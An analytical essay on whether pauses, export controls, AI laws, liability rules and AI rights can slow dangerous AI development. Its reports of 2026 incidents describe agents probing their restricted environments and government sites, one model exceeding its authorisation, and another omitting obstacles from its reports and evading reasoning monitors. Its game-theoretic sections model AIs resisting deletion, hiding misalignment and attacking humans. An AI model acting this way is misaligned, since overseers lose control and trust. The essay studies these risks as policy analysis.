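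Restricting a risky technology is not always wise. The case studies behind AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* include nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In a pandemic, avoiding those trials could delay a vaccine, and the delay could kill more people than the trials would endanger.

Restrictions are easier to maintain when few people can do the work. Recombinant DNA was a young field in 1974, and its leading scientists signed the call for a pause. Most also depended on public funding, so the NIH could enforce the later rules by withholding it. Only a few companies can train frontier AI, but private investors fund most of that work, so a government can't stop these companies by cutting grants. The number of capable developers will also grow as training needs less compute.

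*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent the spread of existing technology. Innovation needs capital, education, the rule of law and a chance of future profit, and few countries have all four. Copying a finished design is much easier. Restricting new frontier models should therefore work better than trying to recall models that people have already downloaded. The argument is weaker where two innovative countries compete, as the United States and China do in AI.

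Restrictions are also easier to enforce when violations are visible. A government can't run a large nuclear power station in secret, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Frontier AI falls between these cases because a large data centre is hard to hide, but nobody can tell from outside whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

A substitute makes a restriction easier to accept, but it can also make the restriction backfire. The United States could give up biological weapons more easily because it had nuclear ones. Germany could close its nuclear reactors because it had coal, but burning that coal killed people. During an AI pause, many customers could use existing models instead of newer ones. But those models would be a poor substitute for a government that wants the strongest possible cyberweapon or a company that wants to automate its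 research, and either might turn to a secret programme or a foreign supplier.

AI's military and commercial value seems to set it apart most from the technologies that were successfully restricted. Recombinant DNA had commercial promise in 1974, but pausing it didn't require shutting down a large industry. American leaders could also doubt that biological weapons were much use to a country with a nuclear arsenal, though Soviet leaders evidently disagreed and employed tens of thousands of people in their weapons programme. AI already earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year, and the US and Chinese governments both consider it strategically important. AI also differs in a way that favours restraint, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its own developer along with everybody else. That gives developers a selfish reason to hold back, but only if they believe in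 the danger.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often restrictions succeed. Maas has listed about 160 candidate examples of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says many still need much more investigation. Some technologies may have stalled because they were expensive or worked badly, whatever people said about ethics at the time. A list of abandoned technologies also leaves out those that people tried and failed to stop, because those are now in ordinary use.

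The five cases here are famous partly because something unusual happened in each. Secrecy also distorts the record, since a hidden programme that never had an accident or a defector would still look like successful restraint. Recombinant DNA may be the most misleading of the five as a model for AI, because the pause was short, the scientists agreed to it and the danger was almost imaginary. The pause did not test whether they would have suspended their experiments for ten years if the danger had been real.

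## Have rules and pauses slowed dangerous AI development so far?

Restrictions on frontier AI are recent. The United States has limited chip sales to China since October 2022, the European Union and several American states have passed AI laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work in 2026.

If rules and pauses have slowed dangerous development, capabilities grew more slowly than they otherwise would have, projects finished later than planned, or harmful incidents became rarer, but all of these are hard to judge. Companies miss deadlines for ordinary reasons, and incident counts rise when people look harder. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Google disclosed in September what its model had done in May. We therefore can't tell from the disclosures between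 July and September whether the danger was rising or falling.

### The capability trend

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

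Progress sped up in the same years that governments began to restrict AI. That doesn't prove the restrictions had no effect, because progress might have been even faster without them. The chip controls targeted China, while American companies set most of the records. Most legal duties on frontier developers began in August 2025 or later, and a model released in 2026 may reflect decisions made long before.

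The index also can't detect short pauses. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause by the leader holds the record back by about half a point, and a six-week delay by 1.6 points. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, scored 162.5, but Epoch's 90 per cent interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The leader would have to pause for about five and a half months to forgo 6.5 points, the width of that interval. If a rival released a stronger model in the meantime, the record would keep rising.

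Apparent slowdowns can also happen by chance. Between late April and the end of July 2026, the record rose by less than one point, compared with nearly four expected from the trend. OpenAI's first pause came too late to have caused this. A lasting slowdown would be easier to see, since halving the pace would leave the record seven points below the trend after a year.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the American government stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips, and the government banned sales of the H800 to China a year later. The government has since loosened some of the limits. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip than any it could legally sell there before, in return for a quarter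 of the revenue.

The controls did cause shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. A missed schedule is better evidence of a slowdown than a trend line, but the report relies on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek might have been late anyway.

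Smuggling weakens the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in data centres abroad. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass to tighten the controls. One, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

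Critics of the controls say chip scarcity led Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s and put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. Its engineers reserved part of each chip for communication to compensate for the slow connections between chips, which they would have needed to do less with unrestricted chips.

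Amodei disputes that this was a break with the past. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from early 2025, he says that training costs for a given quality were already falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a six-month-old model should cost half as much as the original did. He thinks DeepSeek made real innovations but that its costs still fit this trend. Amodei supports the controls and runs a competing company, so he isn't neutral. But his argument has a sound basis, because every developer pays for compute and has a reason to save it.

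Even if scarcity spurred better methods, the controls could still have slowed China. Suppose the controls leave Chinese developers with a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have, and the shortage leads them to methods that are twice as efficient. Those developers can then do half as much as they could without controls. The controls would backfire more clearly if the developers published their methods, as DeepSeek often does. American companies could then apply the methods to a full supply of chips, which would speed up frontier AI development.

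Among the models Epoch has scored, the first Chinese model to beat GPT-4's original score came 18 months after GPT-4's release. Since mid-2025, the lag has usually been four to seven months. The controls haven't stopped China from catching up. They may have made it harder, but Epoch's index can't separate their effect from the effects of copying, smuggling or better Chinese research.

### What the AI laws require

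The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, order a model off the European market.

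In July 2026 the EU postponed a different set of duties, which apply to companies that build or use AI systems for high-risk purposes such as screening job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now begin in December 2027 or August 2028. The postponement hardly affects frontier training.

American states have concentrated on transparency. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, with 72 hours to report an incident, but does not take effect until January 2027. Its original text would have forbidden the release of models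 that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version closer to California's. An Illinois employment law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring.

None of these state laws requires official approval before a company trains or releases a model, so they could slow development only indirectly, for example through paperwork or fear of embarrassment. Even these modest rules took a long time to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that SB 53 passed almost three years after ChatGPT came out. Congress has done less. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by late November, though this could change when Democrats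 take control of both houses in January.

A company's written safety framework may also reveal little about what it does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but uses its Responsible Scaling Policy for real decisions. This is some evidence for Bostrom's worry about safety theatre, though it doesn't show that the extra document displaced better work.

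Companies have kept AI products out of Europe, but two clear cases involve privacy and competition law rather than AI law. In June 2024 Meta paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts after talks with the Irish privacy regulator, and said it therefore couldn't launch its assistant there, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta halts collection of EU AI data*. It launched a limited version the following March. More recently, Apple withheld its new Siri from Europe because competition law would have given rival assistants the same access to users' data, as thezvi explains in *AI #173*. In both cases Europeans waited while the companies went on developing AI and selling it elsewhere. A delay like that protects Europeans from a harmful product, but does little to protect them from a danger that could spread from a data centre in another country.

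### What the companies stopped

The companies' own pauses applied to work that the laws did not restrict. The table includes two release decisions because they also affected who could use the strongest models.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | General release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
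| Anthropic, August 2026 | External cyber evaluations and some riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after nearly two months |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

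OpenAI's first pause stopped one stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. This stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August. The company used the time to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring.

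The monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute the monitored models use. If every research model needed monitoring and OpenAI bought no more chips, about 83 per cent of the compute would remain for research. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research would go about 9 per cent slower. OpenAI would lose about a month's progress a year, twice the length of the summer pause, but its researchers would learn what their models were doing.

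OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents in its internal systems. It had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also cut off the models' internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, separately found new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the repairs.

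Before restarting, OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Any future pauses may also last only until engineers fix a particular fault, much less time than the years of alignment research that Lifland and MIRI have in mind.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to better protect its model against theft and improve its alignment. Outsiders never saw the original date, but *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties, so even this critic believes there was some delay.

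Smaller research projects continued during Anthropic's pause, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time. The real delay is probably shorter than the pause, then. Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, many of them from training teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Keeping these people in safety work could slow capabilities progress for longer than six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

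Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to a METR study cited by UNN, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If losing that help would halve the pace of research, 14 days without any of it would delay progress by about seven days, and 90 days would delay it by about 45. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using older models. A two-week wait therefore mostly gives people time to examine the new model before using it to develop the next one.

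### Did rivals gain, and did the danger fall?

The best evidence that a company lost ground by being cautious comes from Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. Epoch's index is consistent with this, since OpenAI released all the record-setting models during those months, but it can't show what the record would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos in February.

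Whether rivals gained from the later pauses is less clear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, soon after its first pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's latest Fable model on a test of professional work. OpenAI chose that comparison, but the company doesn't seem to have fallen far behind. Anthropic also kept releasing products before its latest delay, which won't affect its releases until the postponed model would have been ready.

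Investors stayed interested too. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, even though it warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). So OpenAI and Anthropic appear able to afford pauses of a few weeks. A smaller company with one main product might find them harder to survive. Nobody has tried a year-long pause.

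It is less clear whether the danger fell. The companies repaired real weaknesses, so a system that tried to escape in December would probably have found it harder than in July. The evidence about the models' own behaviour is less encouraging. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within its instructions and authorisation. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had alignment results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests, according to the technical report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

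Cancelling GPT-6.1 may still have been right, since it kept customers from receiving a model that OpenAI itself considered worse behaved. But the two months apparently didn't produce a large advance in alignment, and the new model was more capable. It was the first OpenAI had released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, its measure of how far a model can speed up AI research.

### Models that run before release

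Release rules miss a large part of the problem because companies use their strongest systems for months before selling them, testing them, writing software with them and using them to help build the next ones. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research system that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. A test required before release would not have applied to it.

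Existing laws only lightly regulate AI models before release. The EU's AI Act generally leaves research and testing alone until a company puts a model on the market. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. But a system can improve a lot in three months, and the state has no power to switch it off.

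A rule on release could even lengthen the time that companies use strong systems internally before outsiders see them. Suppose a company starts using a model the day it is finished and would normally release it a month later. If the law requires a 90-day review before release, the company may use the model internally for four months. During that time the model can help train a successor, which might be finished before anyone outside has seen the first one. The public would also know less about the most capable models, since on Epoch's trend an extra 90 days would put the best public model about 3.5 points further behind the best private one.

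Something like this happened with Mythos, though by choice. Anthropic describes Fable 5, released in June, as a model of the same class made safe for general use. The best model released by early February scored 156.2 on Epoch's index, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. If the February model was already about that strong, people who judged AI by public models were more than five months behind.

Holding a model back still prevents some harm, because criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach, and the company can withdraw it from its own staff much more easily than from millions of customers. Companies also need sales, so few would hide a profitable model for long just to avoid a review. But they have less reason to release a model if its most valuable use is speeding up their own research, and METR's finding suggests that this use is already valuable.

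The effect therefore depends on what people may do with the model during the review. A longer review gives evaluators more time if the model is confined for testing, but gives the model more time to cause harm if thousands of copies are doing AI research. OpenAI acknowledged in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as models become more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since restricted internal use, OpenAI as part of its September pause and Anthropic by postponing the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

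Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before training starts and another before internal use, and to let authorities stop either the training or the use. Evaluators with the same access as an employee could then check what happens between the two assessments. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that companies have so far given evaluators less access than this, partly to protect trade secrets. Stopping all internal use until a review was complete would prevent unseen work on a successor, but it would keep the model from the safety researchers who need to study it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to avoid this problem by letting those researchers use the model once the company considers it safe to run internally.

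## Should AI agents be held in check by liability or by retaliation?

Most of the rules described so far try to stop a dangerous system before it does harm. Governments could instead let development continue and impose liability for damage an AI causes. Liability is a legal duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm one has caused. It works only if the victim can identify the wrongdoer, the wrongdoer owns enough to pay, and there is a working court that the wrongdoer obeys or is too weak to defy.

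Retaliation, in which the injured party or its allies punish the wrongdoer directly, needs only power. States rely on it because no world court can compel them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites research by the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that informal sanctions can settle disputes in small, close-knit communities, where the same people deal with one another repeatedly. Retaliation is more dangerous between strangers or enemies. Each side may respond to an attack with a heavier one, and a side that expects an attack gains by striking first. Retaliation also doesn't restrain a much stronger opponent.

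### Making developers pay

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a liability rule as an alternative to a pause. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners and kills everyone before anyone can stop it. Hanson worries about this less than many people do, but he wants a rule that would help a lot if the danger is real and do little harm if it isn't, so that policy doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk.

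He argues that several things have to go wrong for a foom to happen. The AI has to make huge improvements in secret, change its values and hide its plans until nobody can resist it. There should be many near misses for each time all of this happens, in which the AI fails to hide its plans or breaks free but can't do much damage. If near misses were expensive for developers, and more expensive the closer they came to disaster, the precautions developers took against them would also help prevent the disaster itself.

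Hanson would set the damages at

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* and *F* are settings that policymakers choose, and *N* is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
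- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, an AI that does $10 million of harm with four of these warning signs costs its owner $11 million × 2⁴, or $176 million. The same harm would cost $11 million with no warning signs and $2.8 billion with all eight. Because *M* is added to the harm before multiplying, even a $1,000 loss would cost about $256 million with all eight signs.

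The liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts usually ask about carelessness after a car accident, because people know what careful driving looks like. They apply strict liability to dynamite and pet tigers, where the right amount of care is harder to judge, and Hanson thinks AI belongs with these. But victims would still have to prove the warning signs, and when *F* is 2, each sign they prove doubles the damages. To prove one of the signs, negligent monitoring, they would have to show that the developer was careless, which strict liability is supposed to make unnecessary.

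### Harm that no court can reach

Nobody can sue after human extinction, which is why Hanson's proposal depends on near misses. But a near miss leads to damages only if it hurts someone. If an AI broke into the control systems of several nuclear arsenals and its developer shut it down just in time, there might be no victim with a loss to claim for. A regulator could fine the developer, but it would then need its own rules about which behaviour is dangerous.

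Punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, can make up for some of the cases that never reach court. If victims collect for only one harm in four, damages must be four times the harm for a developer to face the full cost of its actions. The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe that no courts would survive. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the developer should owe an extra $100 billion for each near miss. These figures are invented, but Hanson's formula could produce such a sum for a case with $10 million of harm and all eight warning signs if *F* were about 3.1.

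Few companies could pay that much. A company with $1 billion in assets loses the same amount whether a court awards $1 billion or $100 billion, so the larger award gives it no extra reason to be careful. Hanson would therefore require anyone at substantial risk of liability to prove that they could pay, normally by buying insurance. A developer with a risky project would then pay higher premiums before any accident happened. If an insurer thought there was a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 billion award, it would charge at least $100 million a year.

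Compulsory insurance also helps with overconfidence. A developer that is sure its system is safe doesn't expect to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects it. It would still have to persuade an insurer, whose own money is at stake, that the system is safe. But insurers normally set prices using past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. An insurer can also go bankrupt. One sympathetic assessment of Hanson's idea suggested requiring the most ambitious developers to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover. Its rough guess was that liability would still provide only about a tenth of the ideal incentive.

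Heavy damages could also make companies secretive. Anthropic found its 2026 incidents by searching its own test records. Under Hanson's formula, signs of deception or poor monitoring in such records could multiply the damages for any harm, so a company might prefer not to search them. Lower damages for developers that report promptly would reduce this problem, as would a legal duty to keep records, although that duty would again require inspectors.

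### Could liability amount to a ban?

Compulsory insurance stops AI development as effectively as a moratorium if no insurer offers a policy that developers can afford. Critics say liability rules have held back innovation in small aircraft, and the same could happen to AI if courts kept raising damages awards.

The sympathetic assessment gives rough odds for what would happen if countries agreed on such a rule. It puts 5 per cent on a permanent ban and 55 per cent on a leaky one, in which established developers postpone risky training while start-ups find ways around the definition of risky software. It gives a 10 per cent chance to the result its author hopes for, a delay of a year or two with more safety research. The remaining possibilities are an oligopoly of a few rich companies (10 per cent) and little effect (20 per cent). These are one person's guesses, but the most likely outcome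 has the same drawback as a pause that binds only the careful.

Yudkowsky said that if the rule were "enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping". It might be even harder to enforce worldwide than a ban, because a government could license insurers that would never pay claims. Inspectors can check whether a data centre is idle more easily than whether a foreign insurer could pay a $50 billion claim.

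Liability avoids some problems of a pause. No official has to decide when development can resume, and developers can lower their costs by making their systems safer instead of waiting. Liability can also be combined with other restrictions. A country could introduce Hanson's rule during a pause, so that developers would already be liable for the cost of accidents when training resumed.

### Who pays for what an agent does?

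Someone harmed by an AI agent may not know whom to sue. One company trains a model, another builds an agent on it, and a customer gives the agent its instructions. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that each of them might blame the others, or say that the agent acted on its own. Existing law on human agents could make this worse, because a person's liability for an agent's wrongdoing depends partly on how much control they had over the agent. Developers could then reduce their liability by building agents that are harder to control. Strict liability for developers would remove that incentive.

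The law could also try to punish the AI agent itself. It relies on incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control human agents, but Kolt doubts that any of these would work well on AI. Fines and prison deter people because people care about money and freedom, which AI agents don't value by default. Often the problem is also incompetence rather than disobedience. If a customer-service agent gives wrong answers in an unfamiliar situation, threatening it won't improve them.

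Agents are hard to monitor because they can work much faster than people can check, and an AI monitor may share their faults. An owner can punish an agent by switching it off, but this harms a business that depends on the agent, and may fail if the agent can resist. Penalizing one copy has little effect if thousands of others keep pursuing the same goal.

Developers could try to make penalties work by building agents that care about their own money and freedom. Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that wants money for itself has a conflict of interest with its user, and an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown.

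Making agents traceable would be safer. Kolt discusses proposals to give each agent an identifier, log what it does and watch its activity in real time. Victims and courts could then find the company or person responsible, who does care about money. These measures wouldn't help much with an agent that had escaped its developer and erased its logs.

### A prisoner's dilemma with AIs

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are more capable than today's, plan strategically, and have goals somewhat different from their owners'. These AIs also have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, meaning that people can't reliably control them but might still defeat them in a fight. The argument requires only that AIs act in ways that advance their goals, not that they be conscious.

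Under current law, such an AI is property. Its owner can delete or retrain it at will, and has good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent is worth less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI can't achieve its goals if it is deleted, so it has reason to resist. If it did, police or soldiers would help the owner.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs in which each side has two moves, one of which is to attack. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

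| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The attacks are all-out because a wounded opponent could recover and hit back.

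The threat of legal punishment doesn't change this result, because the AI already expects its owner to delete it. A right not to be deleted helps only under some assumptions. People could still make the AI work for them almost all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this leaves the AI with a payoff of 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI does better to obey, because fighting would bring it only 1,000.

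But suppose attacking a peaceful opponent brings only 3,999 instead of 5,000. For this arrangement to hold, the AI would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, and there isn't enough for both. People might also withdraw the right as soon as it became expensive, and an AI that expected this would have the same reason to attack as before.

### Trade instead of shutdown

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could sue if the other broke the deal. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, since nobody could enforce it after a successful takeover. But small contracts are enforceable, and the gains from many of them can add up to more than an attack would bring.

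In the example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, both have earned more than 5,000, the most that either could get by attacking. Property also makes liability possible, because an AI that owns something can lose it. Courts could impose small fines for minor offences, or bar an AI from some kinds of business. Previously, the only penalty was deletion.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if each exchange is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 per cent. The same limit applies if each exchange carries a small chance of being the last. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected total is 3,000, which isn't enough to prevent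 an attack. There could be billions of exchanges, or more valuable ones, so this doesn't refute the idea, but both sides have to expect trade to last. If they knew which exchange would be the last, each would plan to attack then, which would give both reason to attack earlier.

Even profitable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first. If peaceful trade is worth *V* to each side, keeping the peace is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will do the same is above

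1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

Each side has to be more than 50 per cent confident when *V* is 6,000, but about 17 per cent is enough when *V* is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, partly to build this confidence, since a government shows that it is serious by giving up some control while it could still keep all of it.

They also cite evidence from human conflicts. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Humans also can't copy themselves or double their abilities in a few months, so evidence about them may not apply to AIs.

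### How tight restrictions could backfire

In this game, tight control over capable AIs makes conflict more likely. If a law required developers to delete every model that showed signs of misalignment and barred AIs from owning anything, a model that expected deletion would lose nothing by trying to escape, even with only a 5 per cent chance of success. If it could instead keep resources worth a tenth of what a successful takeover would bring, it would do better to cooperate unless its chance of success was above 10 per cent. The law would also give it a reason to hide its misalignment during tests. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

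A pause on training creates less of this pressure. It may even make an owner less likely to delete a flawed model, because no better one is on the way. Salib and Goldstein say that forbidding the creation of dangerous AIs until alignment improves "might be wise, if feasible", and they propose rights mainly in case such AIs appear anyway. Their argument therefore supports caution in how governments treat capable AIs that already exist, but it is only a weak argument against a ban on building new ones.

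It also doesn't apply to AIs that people can reliably control. Such an AI would almost certainly lose a fight, and its owner can prevent harm more quickly by switching it off than any lawsuit could. But it is hard to tell when an AI has become too strong for this to work, especially if it hides its abilities. The owner may provoke an attack by waiting too long to offer the AI something better than deletion, or lose a protection that still worked by giving up the off switch too early.

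### What rights would put at risk

The most obvious objection is that these rights would let misaligned AIs become rich. They could spend their money on weapons, political influence or research to make themselves smarter. An AI that would lose a fight today might trade peacefully for years and then win easily.

Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, conflict with a moderately powerful AI is almost certain, so rights can at worst postpone it. This reply is weaker if conflict is less likely than they claim. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI without rights has a 30 per cent chance of attempting a takeover and a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries, for a total risk of 6 per cent. If the wealth it gains through rights raises its chance of success to 80 per cent, rights must cut the chance of an attempt below 7.5 per cent to reduce the total risk.

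To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or influence, or improve themselves without human oversight. They would have to disclose how they used their compute, and would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped an AI gain power, even if the offence had harmed nobody yet. These duties would require much of the monitoring that Kolt considers difficult. They would also bring back some of the tight control that the rights are supposed to replace, though an AI with property would have something to lose by disobeying.

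Another objection is that humans may eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the idea that trade can benefit both sides even if one side is better at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so it can use every chip for something more valuable.

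Whether an AI would hire people or take their resources depends on which resource it lacks. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI short of energy could do maintenance work with less of it than human workers consume, so it would have reason to take their energy instead of hiring them. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that hiring someone can be better than doing the work yourself, not that it is better than robbing them.

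The terms of a peaceful deal also depend on who would win a war. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side then expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it expects 72 per cent from a war and humans expect 8. A peaceful deal is still possible, but would leave humans with between 8 and 28 per cent. If the AI could also win without destroying anything, it would gain nothing by making a deal.

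### Building AIs that obey the law

Developers might avoid the problem by building AIs that obey the law whether or not it benefits them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes giving AI agents legal duties but no rights, and requiring developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. Current systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers wouldn't have to translate each law into code.

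O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when it suits their owner. A henchman is like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't search the car. Liability for owners deters henchmen only when they are likely to get caught. It is weakest in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore see law-following AI as a complement to liability. They suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent for government work or other high-stakes uses should first have to show that it follows the law.

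This avoids giving wealth to AIs and doesn't depend on AIs caring about money. It also requires less of developers than teaching an AI everything people value. But it is still an unsolved alignment problem, as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. An AI that only pretended to respect the law could pass the test before deployment and then behave like one of Salib and Goldstein's strategic players.

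Existing laws were also written with only humans in mind. They rarely limit how many copies of itself an agent may run, for example, because humans cannot copy themselves. Legislators would have to add such limits before law-following agents could obey them.

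## Could powerful AIs take over together, and would restrictions make that more likely?

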